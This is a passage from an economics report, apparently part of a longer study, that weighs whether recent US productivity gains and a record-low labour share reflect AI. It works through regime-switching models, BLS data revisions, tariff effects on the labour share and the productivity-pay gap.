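The model's false alarms make the result less impressive. The real-time probability of a return to high growth had reached 0.72 in 1977, 0.82 in 1986 and 0.67 in 1992, but the retrospective probabilities for those dates are 0.10 or less. Someone who saw the reading of 0.69 for the end of 1998 would have known that three similar readings had been wrong. False alarms tended to come during recoveries, when productivity normally grows fast for a few quarters. The version without pay and consumption gave fewer false alarms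 but detected the return to high growth more slowly. Kahn and Rich checked whether the larger model was fitting noise, and found that it forecast productivity better than the smaller one, both one and four quarters ahead.

The next shift, back to low growth, shows how a data revision can cancel a correct warning. From mid-2005, weak growth in real pay raised the probability of the low-growth regime. The Bureau of Labor Statistics then revised pay upward, and by November 2006 the probability was below 0.05. Kahn and Rich called the episode a false alarm and reported that trend growth was still nearly 3 percent. The Cleveland Fed commentary now dates the slowdown to early 2005, before the warning began.

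The same commentary finds that the model detected the slowdown within about two years. That check uses the data available each August, and the August 2006 edition shows a clear fall in the probability of high growth. The check leaves out the November reading, when the model assigned a probability of more than 95 percent to the wrong regime almost two years after the break.

The San Francisco Fed letter *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (Abdelrahman and Foerster, 2026) gives a less favorable picture of the 1990s. It applies a regime-switching model by Andrew Foerster and Christian Matthes separately to labor productivity and total factor productivity (TFP). With the data cut off at 1997, the estimated probability of a high-growth regime was rising for both measures and was higher for labor productivity, but neither probability was high enough to establish that a new regime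 had begun. The letter used today's revised data, so an analyst in 1997 would have been even less certain.

### Readings for the 2020s

The first sign of faster trend growth in the 2020s came during the pandemic, when employment collapsed and recovered so abruptly that productivity figures for 2020 and 2021 contain extreme outliers. The Kahn-Rich model briefly indicated faster trend growth, but that signal had faded by 2022. Productivity then grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the last three quarters of 2023, but with the data available in August 2024 the model still assigned a higher probability to the low-growth regime.

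Three months later the probability of high growth was 41 percent. Most of the change came from a revision of the national accounts, which raised productivity growth since late 2019 by 0.21 points a year. The revision also raised growth in consumption per hour by 0.28 points and in real pay by 0.35 points, and the Cleveland Fed commentary suggests that these changes may have affected the probability more than the change in productivity did. The 41 percent estimate is close to the historical share, since the economy was in the high-growth regime for about 34 of the 77 years after 1947, or 44 percent of the time.

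The San Francisco letter of May 2026, which uses data through the end of 2025, estimates the probability of the high-growth regime at 57 percent based on labor productivity and 21 percent based on TFP. Neither figure can be compared directly with the 41 percent, which comes from a different model.

The TFP measure behind the lower figure adjusts for utilization, which is how intensively firms use their workers and equipment. If a restaurant serves twice as many customers with the same staff and kitchen, its output per hour doubles although its technology hasn't changed. John Fernald's quarterly series estimates this effect for the business sector and subtracts it from TFP, so utilization becomes a separate item in the breakdown of labor productivity growth.

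*Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026) applies this breakdown to data through the second quarter of 2026. The last row of the table below is the difference between the first two.

| Business sector, % a year | 1996–2004 | 2005–2022 | 2023 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per hour | 3.3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Utilization-adjusted TFP growth | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
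| Capital, utilization and workforce | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Output per hour has grown one percentage point a year faster since 2023 than in the previous regime, but TFP contributed only 0.2 points of that increase. Capital and utilization together contributed 1.3 points a year, nearly double their earlier contribution. By contrast, TFP accounted for most of the difference in growth between the 1996 to 2004 boom and the slower years that followed.

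With a standard deviation of 2.3 points, the formula from the previous section gives a standard error of about 0.64 points for average growth over thirteen quarters. The extra point of growth is therefore 1.6 standard errors, which is below the usual threshold of 1.96 even if the first quarter of 2023 had been chosen in advance as the break date.

Abdelrahman and Foerster are cautiously optimistic because labor productivity also pulled ahead of TFP around mid-1996, before the full benefits of computers appeared. That comparison becomes less reassuring as time passes. By the end of 1999, about three and a half years after the 1996 divergence, the Kahn-Rich model assigned the new regime a probability above 95 percent. The current pickup has lasted about as long, but it is smaller, and smaller changes take longer to confirm.

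Kahn and Rich chose to track labor productivity instead of TFP. They argue in the October 2003 version of their paper that capital per worker can't keep growing by itself, so a lasting rise in it reflects better technology somewhere, such as in the factories that make computers. Transformative AI gives another reason not to rely on TFP. In the simple model Y = AK + BL, output per worker can grow indefinitely as machines accumulate, while A and B, and therefore TFP, stay the same. Low TFP growth is evidence against a surge like the one in the 1990s, but weaker evidence against AI that replaces labor.

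### The latest figures and their revisions

According to Reuters, an upgrade to GDP growth, from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, had signaled the December revision to productivity growth in the third quarter of 2026. The revision also raised the Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimate of productivity growth over the four quarters from 2.1 to 2.4 percent.

The full-year figure is more useful because the strong third quarter mostly made up for a weak start to the year. It is only slightly above 2.15 percent, the midpoint between the two trends in the Kahn-Rich model. In the simple version of the model with σ at 3, four quarters averaging 2.4 percent would raise the probability of the high-growth regime from 50 percent to about 55 percent.

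Revisions of this size are common. RTTNews reported that the Bureau cut its estimate for the fourth quarter of 2025 by a percentage point, and Quartz (2026) described a smaller cut for the first quarter of 2026. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* that output grew 1.7 percent and hours grew 0.3 percent in the second quarter, which implies productivity growth of 1.4 percent. By December the published estimate of productivity growth was 2.1 percent.

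| Productivity growth, annual rate, % | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| First quarter 2026 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Second quarter 2026 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Third quarter 2026 | 3.6 | 4.9 |

The average size of the revisions is about 0.9 points, half the gap between the high and low trends. Two were upward and two downward, so they largely cancel over a year. Revisions that move many quarters in the same direction distort a test more. Each year the Bureau adjusts its monthly estimates of jobs and hours to match more complete records. If the adjustment lowers hours and output stays the same, productivity is higher throughout the period affected. The revision that raised the Kahn-Rich probability to 41 percent went back to 2018.

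### What caused the pickup

The case for AI rests partly on timing. In February 2026 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, director of Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, estimated that productivity had grown about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double its average over the past decade. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that the United States was moving from investing in AI to a "harvest phase", though several more periods of strong growth would be needed to confirm a trend.

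But growth picked up before many firms were using generative AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve Board staff, concludes that the pickup probably reflects factors that predate the technology's spread. It finds that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, and that its effect on aggregate productivity appears small so far. Roytburg reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, gave a similar explanation in September 2026, crediting older automation, capital spending and restraint in hiring after the pandemic.

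This argument is convincing for 2023 but weaker for 2025 and 2026, because AI could have taken over as the source of growth while other influences faded, with no visible change in the aggregate series.

Data by industry can help to separate the two. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, a research firm, noted that output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment there fell, and Fortune quoted Brown's conclusion that AI was making a large contribution. But this industry also sells AI services and runs data centers, so its output per worker can rise because demand is booming and each worker has far more equipment, even if AI does none of the employees' work.

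Li's comparison covers more of the economy. Census surveys show that AI use is highest in professional services, information, finance and education. If AI were driving the pickup, these industries should have contributed more to productivity growth in 2024 and 2025 than they did from 2006 to 2019. The contribution from professional services increased more than that of any other industry, but contributions from the other three did not increase. That is evidence against a broad effect, although two years is a short period and the output of banks and schools is hard to measure.

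AI could also have raised productivity through investment, before changing how most people work. Li finds that capital and utilization account for much of the recent strength, which fits a boom in data centers. But many of the servers are imported. Roytburg cites census data showing net imports of large computers at an annual pace of $450 billion in mid-2026, up from roughly $50 billion a year through 2023. Buying an imported server leaves GDP unchanged, because the purchase adds to investment but the same amount is subtracted as an import. The server raises output per hour only once it is running and producing something that customers pay for.

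Other explanations have nothing to do with AI. Supply chains recovered from the pandemic, which would have raised productivity in 2023 but can't keep raising it. Americans also started more businesses and moved between jobs more often, reversing a decline that some economists had blamed for the slowdown after 2005. Remote work could also be a large factor. The Cleveland Fed commentary cites an estimate that it makes the economy 5 percent more efficient. Spread over five years, that gain would add a percentage point a year to productivity growth, as much as the whole acceleration since 2023, after which the boost would end.

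A gain of that kind raises the level of productivity but not its long-run growth rate. Ethan Harris, an economist writing for the data firm Haver Analytics in August 2026, thinks this is what happened. His chart shows that productivity rose above its 2006–2019 trend after the pandemic and has since run parallel to it. A regime-switching model with two growth rates doesn't account for a one-time step, so it will tend to raise the probability of the high-growth regime while the step is under way.

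Companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026). Executives have an interest in telling investors that their AI spending is paying off, so these statements are better evidence that firms are trying to use AI than that AI has made them more productive.

### The productivity J-curve

Official figures may also miss gains from AI in its early years. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued in 2021 that a major new technology requires large intangible investments, such as retraining staff, reorganizing work and writing software. National accounts count the hours spent on this work but leave out much of what it produces. Measured productivity therefore follows a J-shaped curve, dipping at first and later rising steeply.

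Suppose a company's employees work 100 hours and normally produce $10,000 of output. One year they spend 5 of those hours redesigning the company's work around AI. Sales fall to $9,500, and measured productivity falls 5 percent. The next year they spend all 100 hours on ordinary work, and the new methods raise sales to $11,000. Measured productivity jumps by almost 16 percent. Counting the redesign as a $500 investment would instead show no change in the first year and a gain of 10 percent in the second.

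The J-curve could explain why TFP has grown so slowly while companies invest in AI. This explanation is hard to test with the productivity series alone, because TFP would also grow slowly if AI were having very little effect. Distinguishing the two possibilities requires a separate measure of intangible investment. The earlier evidence is suggestive, but it mostly concerns software and computers, and the 2021 paper's data end in 2017.

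The effect on a break test depends on whether the error changes over time. If the accounts always understate growth by the same amount, the estimated date of a break need not change. If the understatement has grown since 2005, the Kahn-Rich model could have missed a return to faster growth, as Kahn and Rich acknowledge. The error reverses in the harvest phase, when measured growth exceeds true growth, as in the example. A test could then find a break that is partly due to measurement error and date it later than the start of the improvement.

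The length of the dip is uncertain too. The information technology revolution began in the 1970s, but productivity grew slowly for more than twenty years before surging in the late 1990s. If Brynjolfsson is right that the harvest began in 2025, AI has moved through the same stages in a small fraction of that time. Productivity growth of 2.4 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026 is compatible with that claim but slightly below the 2.7 percent estimate that accompanied it.

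## The fall in the US labor share

The labor share should be a more direct sign of decoupling than productivity, because it measures how much of the value of production goes to workers. In the second quarter of 2026, workers in the American nonfarm business sector received 52.8 percent of output, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the smallest share since the series began in 1947. But most of the decline came before generative AI existed, and tariffs explain part of the recent drop.

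### The record since 1947

The US labor share held roughly steady between 60 and 65 percent from the Second World War until early this century, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in a November 2026 speech (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026). Its highest quarterly reading was 66.2 percent, at the end of 1960 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026), and it was still 63.9 percent in the first quarter of 2000 (Popular Information newsletter). Barr dated the start of the decline to 2001 and said it sped up after the pandemic and was especially steep over the past year (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026).

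The newest figures are uncertain because the Bureau of Labor Statistics is still revising them. Its first estimate for the first quarter of 2026 was 54.1 percent (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026), which it later cut to 53.7. In November, the Bureau's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) put the third-quarter share 1.6 percent (a little under 0.9 of a percentage point) below its level a year earlier. The same update shows a fall of 1.8 percent over the year to the second quarter, whereas the September release had implied about 3 percent. The Bureau has therefore revised the second-quarter figure for 2025, 2026 or both, and the record low of 52.8 percent may change too.

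A second measure, based on Commerce Department data, is the pay and benefits of employees as a percentage of gross domestic income, the total income earned in producing GDP. This ratio was 49.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Fortune reported that it was 58 percent in 1980 and 51.4 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) adds that workers are likely to receive less than half of American income over 2026 as a whole, for the first time since the record began in 1929.

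### What each measure counts

The two official measures differ in whom and what they cover.

| | Bureau of Labor Statistics labor share | Commerce Department ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Nonfarm business, about 76% of GDP | Whole economy |
| Work of the self-employed | Counts as labor income, at an estimated wage | Does not count as labor income |
| Homes that people own and live in | Left out | Count as producing income for their owners |
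| Government and nonprofit employees | Left out | Count |
| Taxes on production and imports | Part of output | Part of income |
| Latest level | 52.8% (second quarter of 2026) | 49.6% (third quarter of 2026) |

A self-employed plumber's income combines pay for work with a return on the van and tools, and no record separates the two. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that the self-employed earn as much per hour as employees in the same sector. If employees average $45 an hour, a plumber who works 2,000 hours has $90,000 of labor income in the statistics. If the business earned only $70,000, the other $20,000 appears as a loss on capital. *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin, 2013) estimates that this method produced about a third of the decline in the published share by then.

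A different problem is that some business owners report pay for their work as profit. Many American firms are "pass-throughs", whose profits appear on the owners' personal tax returns and largely escape corporate income tax. A doctor who owns such a clinic can save payroll tax by taking income as profit instead of salary. The national accounts then show less labor income, although the doctor does the same work. Matthew Smith, Danny Yagan, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick attribute about a third of the decline in the corporate labor share since the late 1970s to the growth of pass-throughs. In earlier work with tax records, they found that a firm's profits fell by about three quarters after its owner retired or died, which suggests that most of those profits were pay for the owner's work. The main objection is that Congress created much of the incentive in 1986, but the Bureau's series fell mostly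 after 2000.

Both official measures are also gross of depreciation, so they count money set aside to replace worn-out equipment as nonlabor income. Suppose output is 100, pay is 60 and depreciation is 15. Labor receives 60 percent of gross output and 70.6 percent of the 85 left after depreciation. Now suppose firms buy more short-lived equipment, such as AI chips, so that depreciation rises to 18 and pay falls to 58. The gross share drops by two points, but the net share is 58/82, or 70.7 percent, almost the same as before. Owners gain nothing, because the additional nonlabor income all goes to replacing chips. A boom in data centers could lower the official share in this way.

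Housing helps explain the low Commerce ratio, but not the record low in the Bureau's series, which excludes owner-occupied housing. The national accounts treat homeowners as landlords who pay rent to themselves, and this imputed income involves almost no labor. Long (2026) points out in *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* that rental income grew 92 percent between early 2015 and early 2026, while wages and salaries grew 68 percent.

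The treatment of intellectual property has the largest claimed effect. The Commerce Department began to count software as investment in 1999 and research and development in 2013, and revised earlier decades to match. Under the old rules, a company with value added of 100 that pays its workers 60, including 10 to researchers, has a labor share of 60 percent. The new rules count the research as a product worth 10, which raises value added to 110 and lowers the labor share to 60/110, or 54.5 percent. If only 2 of the 60 went to researchers, the new share would be 58.8 percent. The gap between the two methods therefore widens as research spending grows, and research spending has grown for decades. In *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital* (2020), Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng found that the accounting change explains the whole long-run decline in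 the American labor share.

Their calculation is useful, but the decline is still real. If a company owns a patent or a piece of software that earns money for years, its shareholders receive that income, which the older accounts missed. A decline caused by the growing importance of such assets is a change in who gets paid, and AI models are assets of this kind.

Accounting probably explains only part of the decline. Barr said that a downward trend remains after such adjustments. *A Working Person's Woes* (2026), by the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, reports that workers' share of corporate business income is also at a record low. That measure doesn't require guessing how much of a self-employed plumber's income is pay, and it excludes the rent that homeowners are counted as paying themselves, but pass-through businesses can still distort it.

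### When the decline began

The date when the labor share began to fall depends on the measure. The Bureau's series turns down around 2001, while the Commerce ratio was already falling in the 1980s. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman date the global decline in the corporate labor share to the early 1980s. Koh and colleagues find a gradual decline over most of the postwar period when they count research and software as investment, but no long-run decline when they don't. These dates come from trends and comparisons between periods, not from formal break tests such as those of Andrews or Bai and Perron.

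A formal test for a break in the labor share would need care, because a random walk can produce an apparent break, but a rough calculation suggests that the decline after 2000 is a real change. The share has recently moved by about half a point in a typical quarter. A random walk with steps of that size would usually cover a range of nearly 12 points over the 53 years from 1947 to 2000. The share stayed within a range of about 6 points, so something was keeping it stable before it fell 11 points over the next 26 years.

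That history makes the labor share a poor early warning of AI. Excluding taxes on production, the share fell from 69 to 61 percent between 2000 and 2022, according to Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026). That is an average of about 0.36 points a year. In the earlier example with very rapid growth in effective capital and an elasticity of 1.25, AI lowers the share by slightly less than half a point a year. An analyst would have to detect a small change in the slope of a series that was already falling, and find reason to think the older causes had stopped.

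By 2022, the US labor share was already at its lowest since the Great Depression, according to an abstract by Karabarbounis quoted in *The Record Divide Between Corporate Profits and Worker Pay* (Jayakumar, 2026). OpenAI released ChatGPT in November of that year.

### Why the share fell

Two explanations resemble what economists expect from AI, because in both, capital does work that people used to do. Karabarbounis and Neiman argued in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014) that computers and other investment goods became cheaper relative to consumer goods, so firms bought more of them and employed less labor. Their main evidence is that the labor share fell in most countries and industries, and tended to fall further where investment goods had become cheaper. They estimated that cheaper investment goods explain about half of the global decline.

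Cheaper machines can explain the fall only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor exceeds 1. Karabarbounis and Neiman estimated it at about 1.25, but most other studies put it below 1, which would mean that cheaper machines raised the labor share.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo avoid this difficulty by modeling automation task by task, as Korinek and colleagues do. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), they separate the effects of automation and new tasks on the demand for American labor. Between 1947 and 1987, automation reduced demand by 0.48 percent a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47 percent, so the two nearly canceled. From 1987 to 2017, the losses grew to 0.70 percent a year, while the gains shrank to 0.35 percent. A net loss of 0.35 percent a year for thirty years would lower a labor share of 63 percent by about 6 points, which is close to the actual decline.

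The close match is weaker evidence than it looks because Acemoglu and Restrepo did not directly observe machines taking over tasks in that study. They inferred automation from declines in each industry's labor share that changes in wages and the cost of capital couldn't explain, so a decline caused by weaker unions or higher profit margins would also count as automation. Their separate work on industrial robots measures the machines directly and finds that American areas more exposed to robots lost jobs and pay, but robots are common in only a few manufacturing industries.

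Trade is the leading alternative explanation. When a manufacturer moves labor-intensive work abroad, the remaining domestic production uses less labor per dollar of output. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin found that payroll's share of income fell most in the industries where import competition had increased most. Extending that relationship to the whole economy, they calculated that imports could account for 3.3 percentage points of a 3.9-point decline in the payroll share over about 25 years. But the labor share also fell in retail and wholesale trade, which face little direct foreign competition.

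In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), David Autor, David Dorn and colleagues offered an explanation that covers those industries. Large, highly productive firms tend to spend a smaller share of their revenue on wages, so the national labor share falls when they take business from others. Suppose two firms each produce 50. One pays its workers 35 and the other pays 20, so the combined labor share is 55 percent. Now suppose the second firm grows to 70 and the first shrinks to 30, while each keeps its own labor share. Total pay is then 28 + 21 = 49, and the combined share falls to 49 percent without either firm squeezing its workers' pay or replacing them with machines.

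American census data from 1982 to 2012 fit this account well. Most of the decline came from business moving between firms, and it was larger in industries where sales became more concentrated. The evidence doesn't settle why the superstar firms grew. Large firms can better afford the fixed costs of new software and equipment, so automation could help them win market share. Weaker competition policy is another possible reason.

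Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers argue in *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis* (2020) that the labor share fell because workers lost bargaining power. Workers in unions, large firms and profitable industries have long earned more than similar workers elsewhere. Stansbury and Summers added up these premiums and estimated that they fell from about 12 percent of the net output of nonfinancial corporations in the early 1980s to about 6 percent in the 2010s. If that income went to shareholders, it could account for most or all of the decline in the corporate labor share. The timing again fits poorly, since private-sector unions shrank quickly in the 1980s, well before the sharpest fall in the Bureau's series. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin also found only a weak link between an industry's decline in union membership and its payroll share.

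Taken at face value, these studies explain far too much.

| Explanation | Part of the decline it could explain | Where and when |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper investment goods | About half | Corporations worldwide, from the 1970s to 2012 |
| Automation | Nearly all | US industries, 1987–2017 |
| Import competition | 3.3 of 3.9 points | US payroll share, late 1980s to about 2011 |
| Bargaining power | Most or all | US nonfinancial corporations, 1980s–2010s |
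| Intellectual property accounting | All | US economy, long run |
| Owners' pay reported as profit | About a third | US corporations, since the late 1970s |

These figures shouldn't be added together, because they cover different periods and use different measures, and Autor and colleagues' estimates don't reduce to a single fraction. But the overlap is large. Gene Grossman and Ezra Oberfield reviewed the literature in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* (2022) and concluded that the published explanations together account for the decline many times over.

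They trace much of the problem to comparisons between industries, regions or firms. A researcher may find that industries with more imports had larger declines in the labor share, and then multiply that effect by the national increase in imports. But the comparison shows only how some industries changed relative to others. If workers who lose factory jobs move into labor-intensive services, the national share falls less than the comparison suggests. The causes are also related, since the same industry may buy computers, move work abroad, become more concentrated and lose its unions within a decade. Different studies can then attribute much the same decline to different causes.

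Even if AI does lower the labor share, a similar study of AI could therefore overstate the effect. If the share fell most in industries that use AI heavily, that would be a useful clue, but it would not show how much of the national decline AI had caused. The older explanations also may not apply to the past few years, because nearly all of their data end before the pandemic and none of these economists set out to explain a decline of more than a percentage point in a year.

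### The tariff correction

Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist of S&P Global, considers a falling labor share the "surefire marker" of AI agents, because they are such close substitutes for some workers. Writing for Haver Analytics in July 2026, Prakken concluded that the labor share had not fallen since the release of ChatGPT, and that the official figures showed a decline only because the United States had raised tariffs.

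A customs duty raises the market value of output if firms pass it on to their customers. The money goes to the government, so it is neither labor nor capital income. The Bureau leaves the duty in the denominator when it divides pay by output. Prakken subtracts taxes on production and imports from output first, which leaves only what labor and capital receive.

The table below shows the effect of new duties equal to 1.2 percent of output, in an economy where output starts at 100.

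| | Before the tariff | Firms raise prices by the full duty | Firms pay the duty out of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of output | 100.0 | 101.2 | 100.0 |
| Pay and benefits | 55.0 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| Taxes on production and imports | 8.0 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Income of capital | 37.0 | 37.0 | 35.8 |
| Official labor share, % | 55.0 | 54.3 | 55.0 |
| Labor share without taxes, % | 59.8 | 59.8 | 60.6 |

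In the middle column, the official share falls by almost 0.7 points although workers and owners receive the same amounts as before. Prakken's version correctly stays the same. In the last column, firms absorb the duty, and the corrected share rises because profits have fallen. That rise could hide an equally large decline from AI. Profits have been growing quickly, so firms are probably not absorbing most of the duty, but a flat corrected share doesn't prove that nothing has changed.

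The 1.2 percent figure is realistic. The Treasury collected roughly $7 billion a month in customs duties in 2024 and about $30 billion a month by the autumn of 2025. The increase comes to around $280 billion a year, or about 1.2 percent of the roughly $24 trillion in nonfarm business output. The timing also fits, since the labor share fell just as the new tariffs took effect. It fell at annual rates of 4.6 and 5.6 percent in the second and third quarters of 2025, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures published in March 2026.

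The September release can be used to check Prakken's result, because the labor share equals unit labor costs (pay per unit of output) divided by the price of output. The table shows this ratio, calculated from the Bureau's indexes for the business sector and scaled to match the published 52.8 percent. For the first quarter of 2026, it is within 0.1 percentage points of the published share.

| Quarter | Unit labor costs, 2017 = 100 | Price of output, 2017 = 100 | Implied labor share, % |
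|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter 2023 | 116.6 | 121.1 | 54.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | 121.1 | 125.1 | 54.6 |
| First quarter 2025 | 123.3 | 126.1 | 55.2 |
| Third quarter 2025 | 122.6 | 127.8 | 54.1 |
| First quarter 2026 | 123.7 | 130.2 | 53.6 |
| Second quarter 2026 | 124.0 | 132.5 | 52.8 |

From early 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, to the first quarter of 2026, the official labor share fell by about 0.7 points. Tariffs alone should have lowered it by about 0.65 points. The corrected share hardly changed, so Prakken's conclusion holds for the period it covers.

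The official labor share fell by another 0.9 points in the second quarter of 2026. Tariffs could have caused that fall only if duties had risen by about $400 billion a year within three months, which is more than the total collected at the 2025 rate. If duties stayed near the 2025 rate, the labor share corrected for tariffs was about 0.85 points lower that quarter than in early 2023.

The November figures, which include the later revisions, give a similar result. The official share fell 1.2 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2025 and another 1.6 percent over the following year, a total of 2.8 percent, or about 1.5 points. Subtracting 0.65 points for tariffs leaves a decline of almost 0.9 points. But the share had risen by about 0.2 points between early 2023 and the start of those two years, so the decline since ChatGPT's release is about 0.7 points. The third-quarter share may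 be lower once the Bureau incorporates December's upward revision to output.

Rising prices are a simpler explanation than AI for the second-quarter drop. Unit labor costs rose at an annual rate of only 1.2 percent, while the price of business output rose at 7.4 percent and nonfinancial corporations' profits per unit of output rose at 43 percent. Fuel had become more expensive during the war with Iran. Oil companies employ few people for each dollar they earn, so a higher oil price adds far more to the value of output than to pay. Wages in other industries also take time to catch up with inflation. If this is the reason for the drop, the labor share should recover at least partly as wages adjust. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported a first estimate that unit labor costs fell at an annual rate of 0.7 percent in the third quarter, so the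 labor share must have fallen again unless prices fell at least as fast.

Tariffs cannot explain the latest drop in the Commerce ratio either. To lower the ratio from 51.4 to 49.6 percent in one year, additional duties would have to equal about 3.6 percent of national income, or more than $1.1 trillion. Revisions probably account for some of the drop. Daily Tidings' *Oregon Paychecks Fall Behind* gives 51.0 percent for the first quarter of 2026, which would hardly put the year's average on track to fall below 50 percent.

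Long, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, makes a broader version of Prakken's argument. Taxes on production and imports grew 87 percent between early 2015 and early 2026, faster than wages and salaries, so the government received part of what workers appear to have lost to shareholders. But after-tax corporate profits grew 113 percent over the same period. Long replies that companies kept most of the increase for investment and that dividends and interest grew more slowly than wages. Retained profits still belong to shareholders, however, so they are also income from capital.

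Corporate returns also suggest that capital has gained, but earlier than an AI explanation would predict. According to Phillips, JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli found that nonfinancial corporations have earned an unusually high return on their capital, which shifted to a higher level after the pandemic than before it. That shift came before most firms had used generative AI.

The corrected figures rule out a large, rapid effect of AI on the labor share up to early 2026, but not a small one. An effect of half a point a year would have lowered the share by about 1.6 points by then, and the corrected series shows no such decline. But in Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario, the share is only 0.6 points lower by 2030, which is less than the effect of the 2025 tariffs.

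## The gap between productivity and pay

The labor share counts a chief executive's bonus and a cleaner's wages as the same kind of income. A better-known chart compares productivity with the pay of typical workers, and the two have been diverging since the late 1970s. Most of that gap reflects growing inequality among workers, so it isn't proof that output decoupled from labor long before AI. For detecting AI, it matters more whether pay growth still rises when productivity growth does.

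### What the chart measures

The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to labor unions, produces the chart. The version in its *The widening productivity-pay gap* runs to the third quarter of 2026. Since the end of 1979, productivity has risen 96 percent and typical pay 33 percent, so productivity has grown 2.9 times as much.

Typical pay here means the average hourly wages and benefits of production and nonsupervisory workers, who hold roughly 80 percent of private-sector jobs, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *The Productivity–Pay Gap*. The average excludes executives and other managers. Productivity covers the whole economy, including government, and is net of depreciation.

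The institute adjusts both lines for inflation with a chained consumer price index (*Productivity and pay indexes*, 2025). A chained index accounts for people switching to cheaper goods when prices change, so it rises more slowly than an ordinary one. An earlier version of the chart used a faster-rising index and showed productivity growing 60 percent and typical pay 14 percent between 1979 and 2019, a ratio of more than 4. The current version gives 69 and 24 percent for the same years, a ratio of 2.9. The ratio of the growth rates is a poor guide to the size of the gap, because pay fell relative to productivity by almost the same amount in both versions, 29 percent in the old and 27 percent in the new.

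### Splitting the gap into three parts

The identity that ties the labor share to productivity also gives a way to split the gap. As before, W is average hourly compensation, P is the price of output and Y/H is output per hour. Let M be the hourly compensation of the median worker, who earns more than half of all workers and less than the other half, and let C be the level of consumer prices. Then

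(Y/H) / (M/C) = (W/M) × (1/labor share) × (C/P)

The ratio of productivity to the median worker's real pay rises if average pay grows faster than median pay, if the labor share falls, or if consumer prices rise faster than output prices.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Growing inequalities, reflecting growing employer power, have generated a productivity–pay gap* has the numbers for 1979 to 2019. Net productivity rose 72.0 percent measured at output prices and 59.7 percent at consumer prices. Average real compensation rose 48.4 percent and median compensation 16.3 percent. Productivity therefore grew by a factor of 1.720/1.163 = 1.48 relative to median pay, which splits into

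- 1.484/1.163 = 1.276 from average pay outgrowing median pay
- 1.597/1.484 = 1.076 from the fall in the labor share
- 1.720/1.597 = 1.077 from consumer prices outpacing output prices

In logarithms, where the factors add up, unequal pay accounts for 62 percent of the gap and the other two factors account for 19 percent each. These shares have changed a good deal over time.

| Contribution to the gap, points a year | 1979–1995 | 1995–2000 | 2000–2007 | 2007–2019 |
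|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pay outgrowing median pay | 0.74 | 1.09 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Fall in the labor share | 0.14 | −0.53 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Consumer prices outpacing output prices | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Total gap | 1.12 | 1.04 | 1.29 | 0.62 |

Only the labor share part of the gap measures whether output is growing faster than the total pay of all workers, and the previous section already covers that evidence. AI could also widen the part due to pay inequality if it replaced typical workers and enriched a few engineers and executives. But that part grew fastest in the late 1990s, when the labor share was rising.

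The boundary between labor and capital income is also blurred. In a 2015 briefing paper for the Economic Policy Institute, Josh Bivens and Lawrence Mishel point out that the national accounts treat executives' gains on stock options as pay, although those gains depend on share prices. If AI companies pay their staff largely in shares, some of the return on AI will count as labor income.

### A broken link or a bad comparison

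The institute interprets the chart as showing that productivity growth no longer reliably raises most workers' pay. It argues that policymakers let unions shrink, the minimum wage erode and unemployment stay too high, so employers no longer had to pass productivity gains on to most workers.

Martin Feldstein, a Harvard economist, argued in 2008 that the gap between productivity and pay came from a faulty comparison. When he used the average compensation of all workers instead of typical wages, and deflated it by the same price index as output, he found that pay had grown at about the same rate as productivity since 1970. Robert Lawrence later reached a similar conclusion for the decades before 2000, but accepted that a real gap had opened since.

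*Productivity and Pay in the United States and Canada* (Greenspon, Stansbury and Summers, 2021) shows how much these choices matter. American net productivity grew 1.3 percent a year from 1976 to 2019.

| Growth of real hourly compensation, 1976–2019, % a year | Output prices | Consumer spending (PCE) prices | Consumer price index (CPI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average worker | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Median worker | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

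The gap between productivity growth and pay growth ranges from zero to 0.9 percentage points a year. Using the average worker's pay instead of the median worker's narrows the gap by about 0.6 points under any of the three price indexes.

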